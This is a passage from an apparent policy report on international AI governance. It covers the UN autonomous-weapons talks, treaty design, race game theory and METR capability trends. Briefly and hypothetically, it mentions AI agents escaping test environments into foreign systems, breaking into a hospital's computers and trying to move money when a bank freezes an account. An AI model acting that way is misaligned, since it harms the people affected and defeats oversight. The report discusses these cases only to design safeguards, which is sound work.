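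## Winning over rival states and companies

Penalties and compensation rules apply only to states that have joined a treaty, and the states with the strongest AI have the least reason to join. Talks on autonomous weapons show how such states respond when others ask them to give up a power. Since 2013, governments have discussed a ban on letting machines choose whom to attack, the longest attempt to use a treaty to deny AI a power.

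### Thirteen years of talks

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who switches it on may not know what, when or where it will hit.

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that the UN debate on autonomous weapons began with a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, an independent expert advising the Human Rights Council. He warned that such weapons could attack civilians in breach of the laws of war. The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then held informal meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016 before setting up a group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

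Progress was slow. In 2018, only 26 of the 88 participating countries supported a complete ban (Meduza, *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН*, 2018). France and Germany instead proposed a political statement on the human role, but that also failed, although Russia was ready to accept it. The experts agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. After a review conference in December 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) complained of "missed opportunities".

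In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to write "elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026.

The experts adopted their text by consensus on 4 September 2026. As the chair summarized it in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript, the text describes autonomous weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires "control and human judgment" to keep their use lawful. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that the Americans and Russians spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement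 that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike.

The experts defined the weapons by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that the words "is capable of" governed the whole definition, whatever purpose a system was designed for. An army therefore cannot avoid the definition by calling a weapon a surveillance drone. The same capability wording appeared in the earlier payments example, but works better for weapons than for bookkeeping, because an army has few harmless reasons to build a machine that can choose whom to kill.

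### Five days in Geneva

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and stalled within hours. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* describes a narrower demand that observers speak only at the end, and says no other state supported it. Either way, the conference could not adopt an agenda without Russia's agreement.

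At UN talks on killer robots, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a binding protocol within a year, while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. On 21 November, the delegates announced a compromise, described in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots*. Experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the participants agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

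The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A treaty is possible, but the experts must again work by consensus, so the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding recommendation in 2028.

The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can stop a decision by objecting. The threat of an objection also changes what the others propose. If 127 states want the text to say that armies "must" do something and one insists on "should", the 127 have to accept "should" or have no text.

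A month earlier, in October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine states that abstained. Under the different rules in Geneva, any one of the five opponents that belonged to the convention could have stopped the same proposal.

The convention's parties have not adopted a new limit on the use of a weapon since 1996. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the *Guardian*, says the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly too harsh, since the parties agreed in 2003 on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions.

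One advantage of consensus is that the United States, Russia, China and India all accepted the September text, so none of them can say that others imposed it. Japan, South Korea and South Africa gave this as a reason to stay in the convention, although South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate at once.

### What each side says it wants

The US delegation told the preparatory meeting in September that the experts needed more time to explain how existing law applies to these weapons and when armies should review modified systems. It asked for a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about what each army does in practice.

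Russia said it saw no "convincing arguments" for extra restrictions on autonomous weapons, because the laws of war already apply in full. It added that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Vadim Kozyulin, an expert at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said in Коммерсантъ's *Машинальный ответ* that Moscow also fears a ban would cover highly automated systems that armies already use. He argued that states should agree on what they are regulating before they set a date for signing.

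The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds objects on principle to letting an algorithm decide who lives, and says the problem is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Like Türk, she also says that nobody can hold a machine accountable.

The majority's argument is mainly about time. Austria said another mandate for discussion would not settle anything the experts had left open. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times.

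Russia is right that existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon. But it does not specify how much a commander must know about the target when a machine makes the final choice, and letting each state decide could produce 128 different standards. Kozyulin's point about definitions has been weaker since September, when the experts agreed on a definition.

The majority is also less united than it appears from the 163 votes. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty at the conference. IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among those seeking a timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 lists both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among those that preferred a non-binding text. France's September statement may explain the difference. France said the new mandate "could be" one for negotiations, but offered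 to accept whatever could win consensus.

### Going ahead without the main powers

Governments that want a binding treaty can wait for the main powers or proceed without them. When talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to ban landmines and later cluster bombs, willing states wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly as a possible forum for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

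The Mine Ban Treaty needed ratifications from any 40 states to take effect, and got them within a year of signing. It now has about 160 parties, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, but it stopped exporting these mines in 1992 and restricted their use for long periods. The treaty's influence has limits. Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Five European parties on or near Russia's border have since left.

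The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications to enter into force, which it did in January 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but all nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, and there is little sign that any of them has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Its parties can still refuse to host nuclear weapons, and some investors have dropped companies that make them.

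Many of the states that signed the landmine treaty had mines to destroy, so it changed what happened on their own territory, whereas the states that signed the nuclear ban had no bombs. A treaty that keeps agents out of courts, elections and customers' bank accounts would resemble the landmine treaty, because every party has courts, elections and banks. A ban on training agents that can copy themselves would resemble the nuclear ban if the United States and China stayed out.

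### Waiting for 44 signatures

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how one country can hold up a treaty that requires the main powers to join. It bans all nuclear test explosions, including the underground ones that an earlier treaty, from 1963, allowed. In 1996, India blocked it in a Geneva forum that worked by consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote that September.

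Leaving that forum did not solve the problem. The treaty is still not in force after thirty years, because all 44 states named in its text, which had nuclear reactors at the time, must ratify it first. About 178 countries have ratified it, but the United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

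The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use. From its adoption to the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly carried out nuclear test explosions. Its supporters also built a working worldwide network of stations that detects explosions. However, nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, and the ban does not bind states that have stayed out.

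| Treaty | What it needs to enter into force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Any 40 ratifications | In force since 1999 |
| Nuclear weapon ban | Any 50 ratifications | In force since 2021 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 ratifications, including developed countries with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions | In force since 2005 |
| Comprehensive test ban | 44 named states | Not in force |

The Kyoto Protocol's rule was a compromise, and it gave Russia great bargaining power. After the United States, which accounted for 36% of the relevant emissions, refused to ratify, the other countries could reach the required 55% only if Russia ratified. Russia did so in November 2004, and the protocol took effect three months later.

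Drafters could copy this rule for agents by requiring ratification by states that together host a certain share of the world's AI computing power. They should first check whether the required share would give any single state a veto. If the United States hosted 70% of that power, any requirement above 30% would give it one.

Different parts of the treaty should probably start at different times. The rules on agents' identity, incident reports and customers' accounts could bind parties after 30 ratifications, since they are useful even among a few states. A limit on training could wait until both the United States and China had joined, so neither government would have to restrict its own developers while the other's carried on. If neither ever joined, the rest of the treaty would still be in force.

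### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

Whether the main powers would ever join depends partly on what they gain from racing. In their September essay, Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. They dispute the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. All of them would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only if she doubts the others will stay.

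Some invented scores show why this matters. The table gives one country's score, and a higher number is better for it.

| Game | This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Race | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 5 | 3 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the stag hunt, holding back scores 4*p* on average and racing always scores 3. Holding back is therefore at least as good when:

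4*p* ≥ 3, or *p* ≥ 75%.

Now suppose that inspectors would warn the country early if its rival started racing, so it could catch up and score 2 instead of 0. Holding back is now at least as good when:

4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) ≥ 3, or *p* ≥ 50%.

The country needs much less trust, although inspection has not made the rival any more honest.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores 5 if the rival holds back, because a lead over a restrained rival is worth more than joint restraint. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the average score for racing is 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Holding back scores 4*p* on average, which would match racing only if *p* were at least 150%. Early warning raises the score for holding back to 2 + 2*p*, which is always one point below racing.

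A treaty for a prisoner's dilemma would therefore need penalties as well as inspectors. If trade sanctions cut the score for racing alone from 5 to 3, the game would become a stag hunt. Future rounds could also help. A country that broke the agreement would gain one point now (5 instead of 4) but lose one in every later round (3 instead of 4), because its rival would start racing too. It would do better to keep the agreement if it valued each round more than half as much as the one before. That reasoning fails if the winner of one round gets a permanent lead.

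The best evidence would be whether a government kept racing when it was sure its rival had stopped. President Trump's public statements point to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would keep racing even then, rather than a stag hunt, in which each would prefer to stop if the other did. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year, that "we're going to keep it that way", and that the country would not be "putting on brakes". This could be a bargaining position.

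Xi Jinping's calls for cooperation do not prove the opposite. A country that is behind could want a joint slowdown because it fears a disaster or because it wants time to catch up, which is the motive Trump suspects.

Landemore and Tang's argument rests on the danger of racing, since they say a temporary lead "might ruin everyone". Suppose a lead is worth 6 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if it ends in disaster, while joint restraint is worth 4. The lead is then worth less on average than restraint once the chance of disaster exceeds one in three. Two governments could agree on everything else about the race and still prefer different outcomes, because one that puts the risk at 5% would prefer the lead and one that puts it at 50% would prefer joint restraint. Better evidence about the danger might therefore help a treaty more than better diplomacy would.

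The behaviour of governments and companies will be better evidence than their speeches of whether they are in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. A government in that position should welcome inspections that apply equally to both sides, and it should slow down when its rival verifiably does. There is little such evidence so far. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, which is consistent with a stag hunt, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model.

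The claim is therefore unproven for the race as a whole, and whether it holds probably depends on which power agents are given. A country gains little by being the only one to let an agent launch nuclear missiles, so assurance that rivals will comply could be enough for that ban. But if only one army had drones that could attack soldiers without approval, it might win battles with them, which explains why the Dutch defence minister called military AI a prisoner's dilemma. Negotiators would do well to start with powers that give little advantage to a country that is alone in granting them.

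### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". Its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share.

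The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". That goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "major" could exclude a drone strike on a single truck. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said more vaguely that the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

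Neither statement is a treaty. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Two days later, American diplomats in Geneva still refused to commit to binding rules on autonomous weapons. The gap between a statement and a commitment was already visible in December 2025, when the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command and communications systems (the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

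An incident channel could still build the assurance that a stag hunt needs. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, a prompt call could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Officials would also learn whether the other side reports its own mistakes. They could start by agreeing on a short list of incidents that always require a call, such as an agent escaping from a test into the other country's systems.

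Washington has taken a softer approach to companies at home. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. No other government is involved, so the accord would give Australia no right to be told about the next Medicare breach. Negotiators could still use it as a starting point, since the six companies would find it awkward to call an outside audit impossible after promising one.

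### The case for keeping control at home

The United States has reasons to object to a treaty besides wanting to win. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Transformer, criticizes many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or for showing the influence of Chinese companies. The plan's supporters can add that a national legislature can correct a bad law within months and that voters can remove the people who wrote it, but cannot vote out a conference of 190 governments.

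They also fear that a world body would give power to authoritarian states, and many of the tools in an agent treaty could indeed serve repression. A register that links every agent to a named person would help police find whoever runs an anonymous news service. Governments could use a power to suspend dangerous agents to shut down one that helps people get around censorship. The UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, began as a Russian proposal, and human rights groups warned that its rules on sharing electronic evidence could help governments pursue critics abroad.

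Events at the Geneva conference support part of this fear. One authoritarian government used the consensus rule to keep observers out of the debate, and Stop Killer Robots says civil society missed many of the discussions that followed. A world forum can therefore give the public less access than a national parliament would.

However, national control leaves people in other countries without protection. American voters can punish their government for a bad rule on agents, but Australians whose health portal an American agent enters cannot, and neither can the foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June. A treaty can protect them and still leave most of the power with national governments. National regulators would grant permits, hold the register and order suspensions, while the international body would set minimum duties and hear complaints. The treaty could forbid member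 states to demand the identity of whoever is behind a foreign agent without a court order, and let them refuse requests that would punish lawful speech. Other countries would then not have to help China suppress dissent, although the treaty would not stop China from doing so itself.

### Access for poorer countries

Many governments in developing countries worry less about what AI agents might do than about never getting them. Dwan, who worked on the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, recalls that developing countries wanted to talk about access, skills and growth. Some suspected that "safety" was a way to keep AI from them, as they believed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had kept nuclear technology from them. She now sees more agreement on managing risks, but India still insisted in the weapons talks that rules must not impede research and peaceful use.

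A treaty that required expensive tests before release would favour countries with laboratories that can run them. If Kenyan farmers had to wait two years for an approved agent that could help them get loans, the delay would harm people who had no part in creating the risk.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers a way to deal with this. In 1990 its parties set up a fund that pays developing countries' costs of replacing the banned chemicals. The protocol also gave those countries extra time to phase out the chemicals and restricted trade in them with states outside the treaty. China and India joined soon after the parties agreed on the fund. An agent treaty could likewise pay for regional testing centres, staff for regulators and the identity systems that small banks would need. It could also promise that an agent which passes the tests will be on sale in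 every member country on equal terms. Companies would resist that clause in markets where they expect to lose money, so the fund might have to cover some of their losses.

### Companies for and against

Companies have reasons to support a treaty as well as to oppose it. A developer that delays a model for safety loses customers to one that doesn't, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage. This competition between companies is the domestic half of the race that Landemore and Tang describe. American companies and officials' main argument against binding rules is that China would win, so an agreement with China would weaken the case against regulation at home. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown.

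Some of the support for these rules is self-interested. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to test, log and insure their agents, and a new competitor may not be able to, so the rules could protect the two companies' market share as well as the public. Basing the heaviest duties on what a model can do and what an agent may access would reduce this effect, since a small firm with a weak model would have few duties.

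Other companies would lose money, because a limit on training would reduce chip sales and a ban on weapons that attack people would reduce defence contractors' business. A single company can also gain from one agreement and lose from another. Bessent said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so a chip maker might welcome a deal that reopened the Chinese market but oppose one that capped how many chips anyone could use.

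DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, fought regulation for years, but during the ozone talks in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It expected Congress to act anyway, did not want American rules that its foreign rivals escaped, and thought it could sell substitutes. AI developers have no substitute to sell, but the other two motives could apply to them. National laws with real penalties, or a successful outcome for California in its lawsuit against OpenAI, would give American companies a reason to ask for a treaty that also binds their Chinese competitors.

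## Updating, relaxing and leaving the agreement

AI agents would keep improving while governments and companies negotiated. METR, the research group now evaluating Anthropic from inside, measures this improvement with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot. Two years of talks would cover six doublings:

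24 months ÷ 4 months = 6, and 2⁶ = 64.

If agents could do 16-hour tasks when the talks began, they could do 1,024-hour tasks by the end, or about six months of full-time work. Ratification would add more time. The landmine treaty took 29 months from Canada's invitation to entry into force, long enough for the length of tasks agents can do to grow by a factor of about 150.

### How far to trust the factor of 64

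The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The table uses the estimates METR (2026) published in January, along with the round figure of four months.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 107 days | Fast end of METR's range for models since 2023 | 113 times |
| 4 months | Round figure | 64 times |
| 131 days | METR's central estimate for models since 2023 | 48 times |
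| 197 days | METR's estimate for models since 2019 | 13 times |

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people to time the harder tasks, which the blogger could not check.

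The newest models are the hardest to measure because they can do most of METR's tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

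The factor by which task length increases is also a poor measure of how much harder the tasks become. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Progress looks slower on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks imply tasks more than thirty times as long. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46%. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide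 some of the progress.

The trend could speed up instead. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent pace was 1.5 to 2.8 times its previous pace and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, Naam cites two economists who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

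Negotiators should not plan a treaty around the figure of 64, but even the slowest estimate in the table is 13. A safety test they chose at the start could therefore be too easy by the time they signed. The treaty should put tests and thresholds where the parties can change them quickly.

### Changing the rules without a new treaty

An ordinary amendment usually binds only the states that ratify it, and the Aarhus amendment on genetically modified organisms took almost twenty years to enter into force. Treaties offer several faster methods, but each reduces public scrutiny.

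A treaty can put its technical details in an annex that is easier to amend than the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most dangerous chemicals in such an annex. After an attack with the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, three governments proposed adding such agents to the list. The parties agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June without ratification. An annex to a treaty on AI agents could hold the safety tests and the format for the agents' credentials.

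When experts can change a treaty's annexes, the public loses a parliamentary vote on each change. That matters little for a file format. But raising an agent's payment limit from €500 to €5,000 also looks technical, and it would expose customers to bigger losses. The treaty should therefore name the annexes that experts may change, and keep spending limits and the list of powers agents may not have out of those annexes.

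Majority decisions can bind even the states that vote against them. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can "adjust" the timetable for phasing out a chemical the protocol already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and other countries. In September 2007 the parties moved developing countries' deadline for phasing out one group of chemicals ten years earlier, and the change bound all parties by May 2008.

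Adding new chemicals still requires an amendment that states must ratify. The parties agreed in 2016 to cover a group of gases used in refrigerators, and the US Senate voted on that amendment in 2022. Ratification took years, but it gave senators a choice they do not get with an adjustment. Citizens of an outvoted country have even less say, because an adjustment binds them even though their government opposed it. Scher and colleagues would go further for speed and let the smallest possible number of governments change the training limits in their draft agreement.

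With an opt-out, a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, but Norway objected in time and still hunts whales legally. An opt-out lets each country decide for itself, but it can exempt the country the rule was mainly meant for. It also means a government can accept a new duty by doing nothing, without parliament's usual approval. A treaty on AI agents could require governments to put each change before their parliaments at least 60 days before the deadline for objecting.

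Scheduled reviews are slower but easier for the public to follow, because campaigners know years ahead when to prepare. The public loses the most scrutiny when a rule expires automatically, since a ban could then end without any politician voting to end it. A review can also remove the need for later renewal decisions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely, though they still hold review conferences.

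An agent treaty could make it easier to tighten rules than to relax them. A two-thirds majority might add an emergency restriction that lapses after a year unless parliaments confirm it. Lifting a ban would need parliaments' approval first. This favours caution but would sometimes keep a useful service off the market, so the procedure for lifting a ban needs a deadline too.

### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

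Finke examined how eight sets of international agreements end, including treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the climate. None specifies when its purpose has been met. Their terms for ending mostly cover cases where a state wants to leave while the danger remains.

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model, and asks when they should raise the cap. He judges possible conditions by four criteria. In order of importance to him, a condition should accurately track the risk, preserve states' sovereignty, be easy to verify and have a successful precedent. His grades for the conditions show how hard it is to satisfy all four criteria.

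| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the cap is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events lead a state to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
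| Safety research and society are better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties will define the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only better preparation is rated highly for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke describes one attempt to measure it, in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

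He therefore recommends combining a five-year cap with conditions for raising it, which a new organisation would propose during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

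Giving the parties the final decision prevents an expert body from imposing conditions that are too strict or too lax. But a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposal, then refuse the extension. Finke suggests reducing this risk by letting an agreed subset of the parties approve the next phase.

### If the rule bars a power

A cap on computing power is only an indirect measure of danger, so the parties would expect to revise it as they learned more. Barring AI agents from a specific power addresses the dangerous act more directly. Finke suggests that limits based on what AI can do might not need a condition for relaxing them, but admits that nobody has a reliable way to define the levels of capability.

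That is too optimistic for some barred powers. A ban on agents holding bank accounts names a specific act, but the reasons for it could weaken if agents became more reliable and banks learned to control them. It therefore makes sense to review this ban, though under different conditions from those for a cap.

The parties can raise a cap on training a little at a time. To relax the ban on agents holding accounts gradually, they would have to permit only limited accounts at first, for example ones with a maximum balance. Mistakes in relaxing the ban would be easier to correct than mistakes in raising the cap, because a government can freeze an account but cannot undo a training run once copies of the model have spread.

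Incident records would be less useful for deciding whether to lift a ban on agents holding accounts than for deciding whether to relax a cap on training. People would still use existing models under a training cap, so regulators could count the accidents. But if agents may not hold accounts, there are no lawful accounts from which to collect evidence. The treaty would have to permit supervised trials, or nobody could show that the ban had become unnecessary.

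Under Finke's plan, the cap ends if the parties agree on neither new conditions nor an extension. This default should change too, so that a barred power stays barred if the parties don't agree.

### Leaving with notice

The notice period also depends on the rule. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a party could leave in time to avoid falling behind. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements.

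A year's notice would be reasonable for leaving a ban on agents opening savings accounts, because no country could gain a comparable military lead by allowing them. The year would also give banks in other countries time to decide whether to accept payments from the departing state's agents. The treaty banning nuclear weapons requires a year's notice, and a state at war remains bound until the conflict ends.

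A notice period delays a departure but does not prevent it. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 after giving notice, and has twice given notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement. States may also dispute whether a withdrawal is valid. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many parties do not recognise the withdrawal.

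The public often has less say over leaving than over joining. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the missile defence treaty without a Senate vote, although joining had required one. In South Africa, by contrast, a court ruled in 2017 that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice of withdrawal. An agent treaty could make such a notice valid only if the state's legislature had voted for it. The departing state should still have to compensate people for harm that its agents caused while it was a party.

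### A review of the ban on bank accounts

Suppose 40 states have barred agents from holding bank accounts in their own names and agreed to review the ban after five years. The plumbing firm's agent can pay bills from the firm's account but cannot have money of its own.

Any party could propose a change a year before the review. A company that wanted a change would have to persuade a government to sponsor it. The proposal would have to be specific. For example, it might allow agents to have accounts of up to €5,000, with a named person liable for the agent and a bank able to freeze the money.

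Anyone who proposes letting AI agents own accounts should have to show a benefit that requires the agent to be the owner. They should also have to show evidence that such accounts are safe, since an agent with its own money is harder to stop. Limiting losses is not such a benefit. If a criminal tricked a plumbing firm's agent, a separate account would limit the firm's loss to the balance in that account, but the firm can already get that protection by opening a second account in its own name.

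The evidence would come partly from a trial in the fourth year. Imagine that banks open 2,000 accounts for agents and record no thefts in a year. When a sample contains no cases, statisticians estimate the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, by dividing three by the sample size:

3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15% a year.

If agents later held 10 million accounts, that rate would mean 15,000 thefts a year. The true figure could be far lower, but the trial could not show it. The calculation also assumes that thefts happen independently, which would be wrong if many agents shared a flaw.

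Existing capability tests would not show whether agents are reliable enough for banking. A bank needs an error rate far below 1%, and METR does not publish time horizons even for 99% reliability, because measuring them would take many more tasks. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so any permission should apply only to agents within the range of capability that the trial tested. The trial should also check whether agents try to move their money when a bank freezes an account.

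To lift the ban, 27 of the 40 parties, or two-thirds, would have to consent, each after a vote in its parliament. A citizens' assembly would consider the proposal first, and governments would publish a poll using one of the methods discussed earlier. A state that voted no could keep the ban for its own banks and refuse payments from agents' accounts elsewhere. If fewer than 27 parties agreed, the ban would remain and be reviewed again two years later.

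The companies that would gain from the change could influence the evidence without falsifying anything. They could pay for several trials and publish only the most favorable results. They could also keep the most important data confidential, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes METR's access as far from the independence standards for bank examiners. For this review, bank examiners could do much of the work themselves, because the law already lets them demand account records. The treaty should require every trial to be registered before it starts. It could also copy a useful feature of METR's report, a list of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

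Supporters of the change could also target small states, which have one vote each. Critics accused Japan of using aid to win votes in the International Whaling Commission, but Japan denied it. Governments should have to disclose any investment or aid that an interested company or state offers them in the year before the vote.

Those who profit from the ban have an easier task, because they need only 14 of the 40 states to keep it. A payment company that fears competition from agents could demand one more trial at every review. To prevent this, the parties could agree in the treaty's first year on how large the trial must be and what result would count as safe, before most companies know whether they will want to keep the ban.

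Finke warns that someone who wants a limit to stay could deliberately cause incidents. For example, a rival could trick an agent into emptying its account during the trial, then cite the theft as proof of danger. If the trick was easy, the theft would reveal a real weakness no matter who was behind it. Investigators should therefore publish who caused the theft and how hard it was to carry out.
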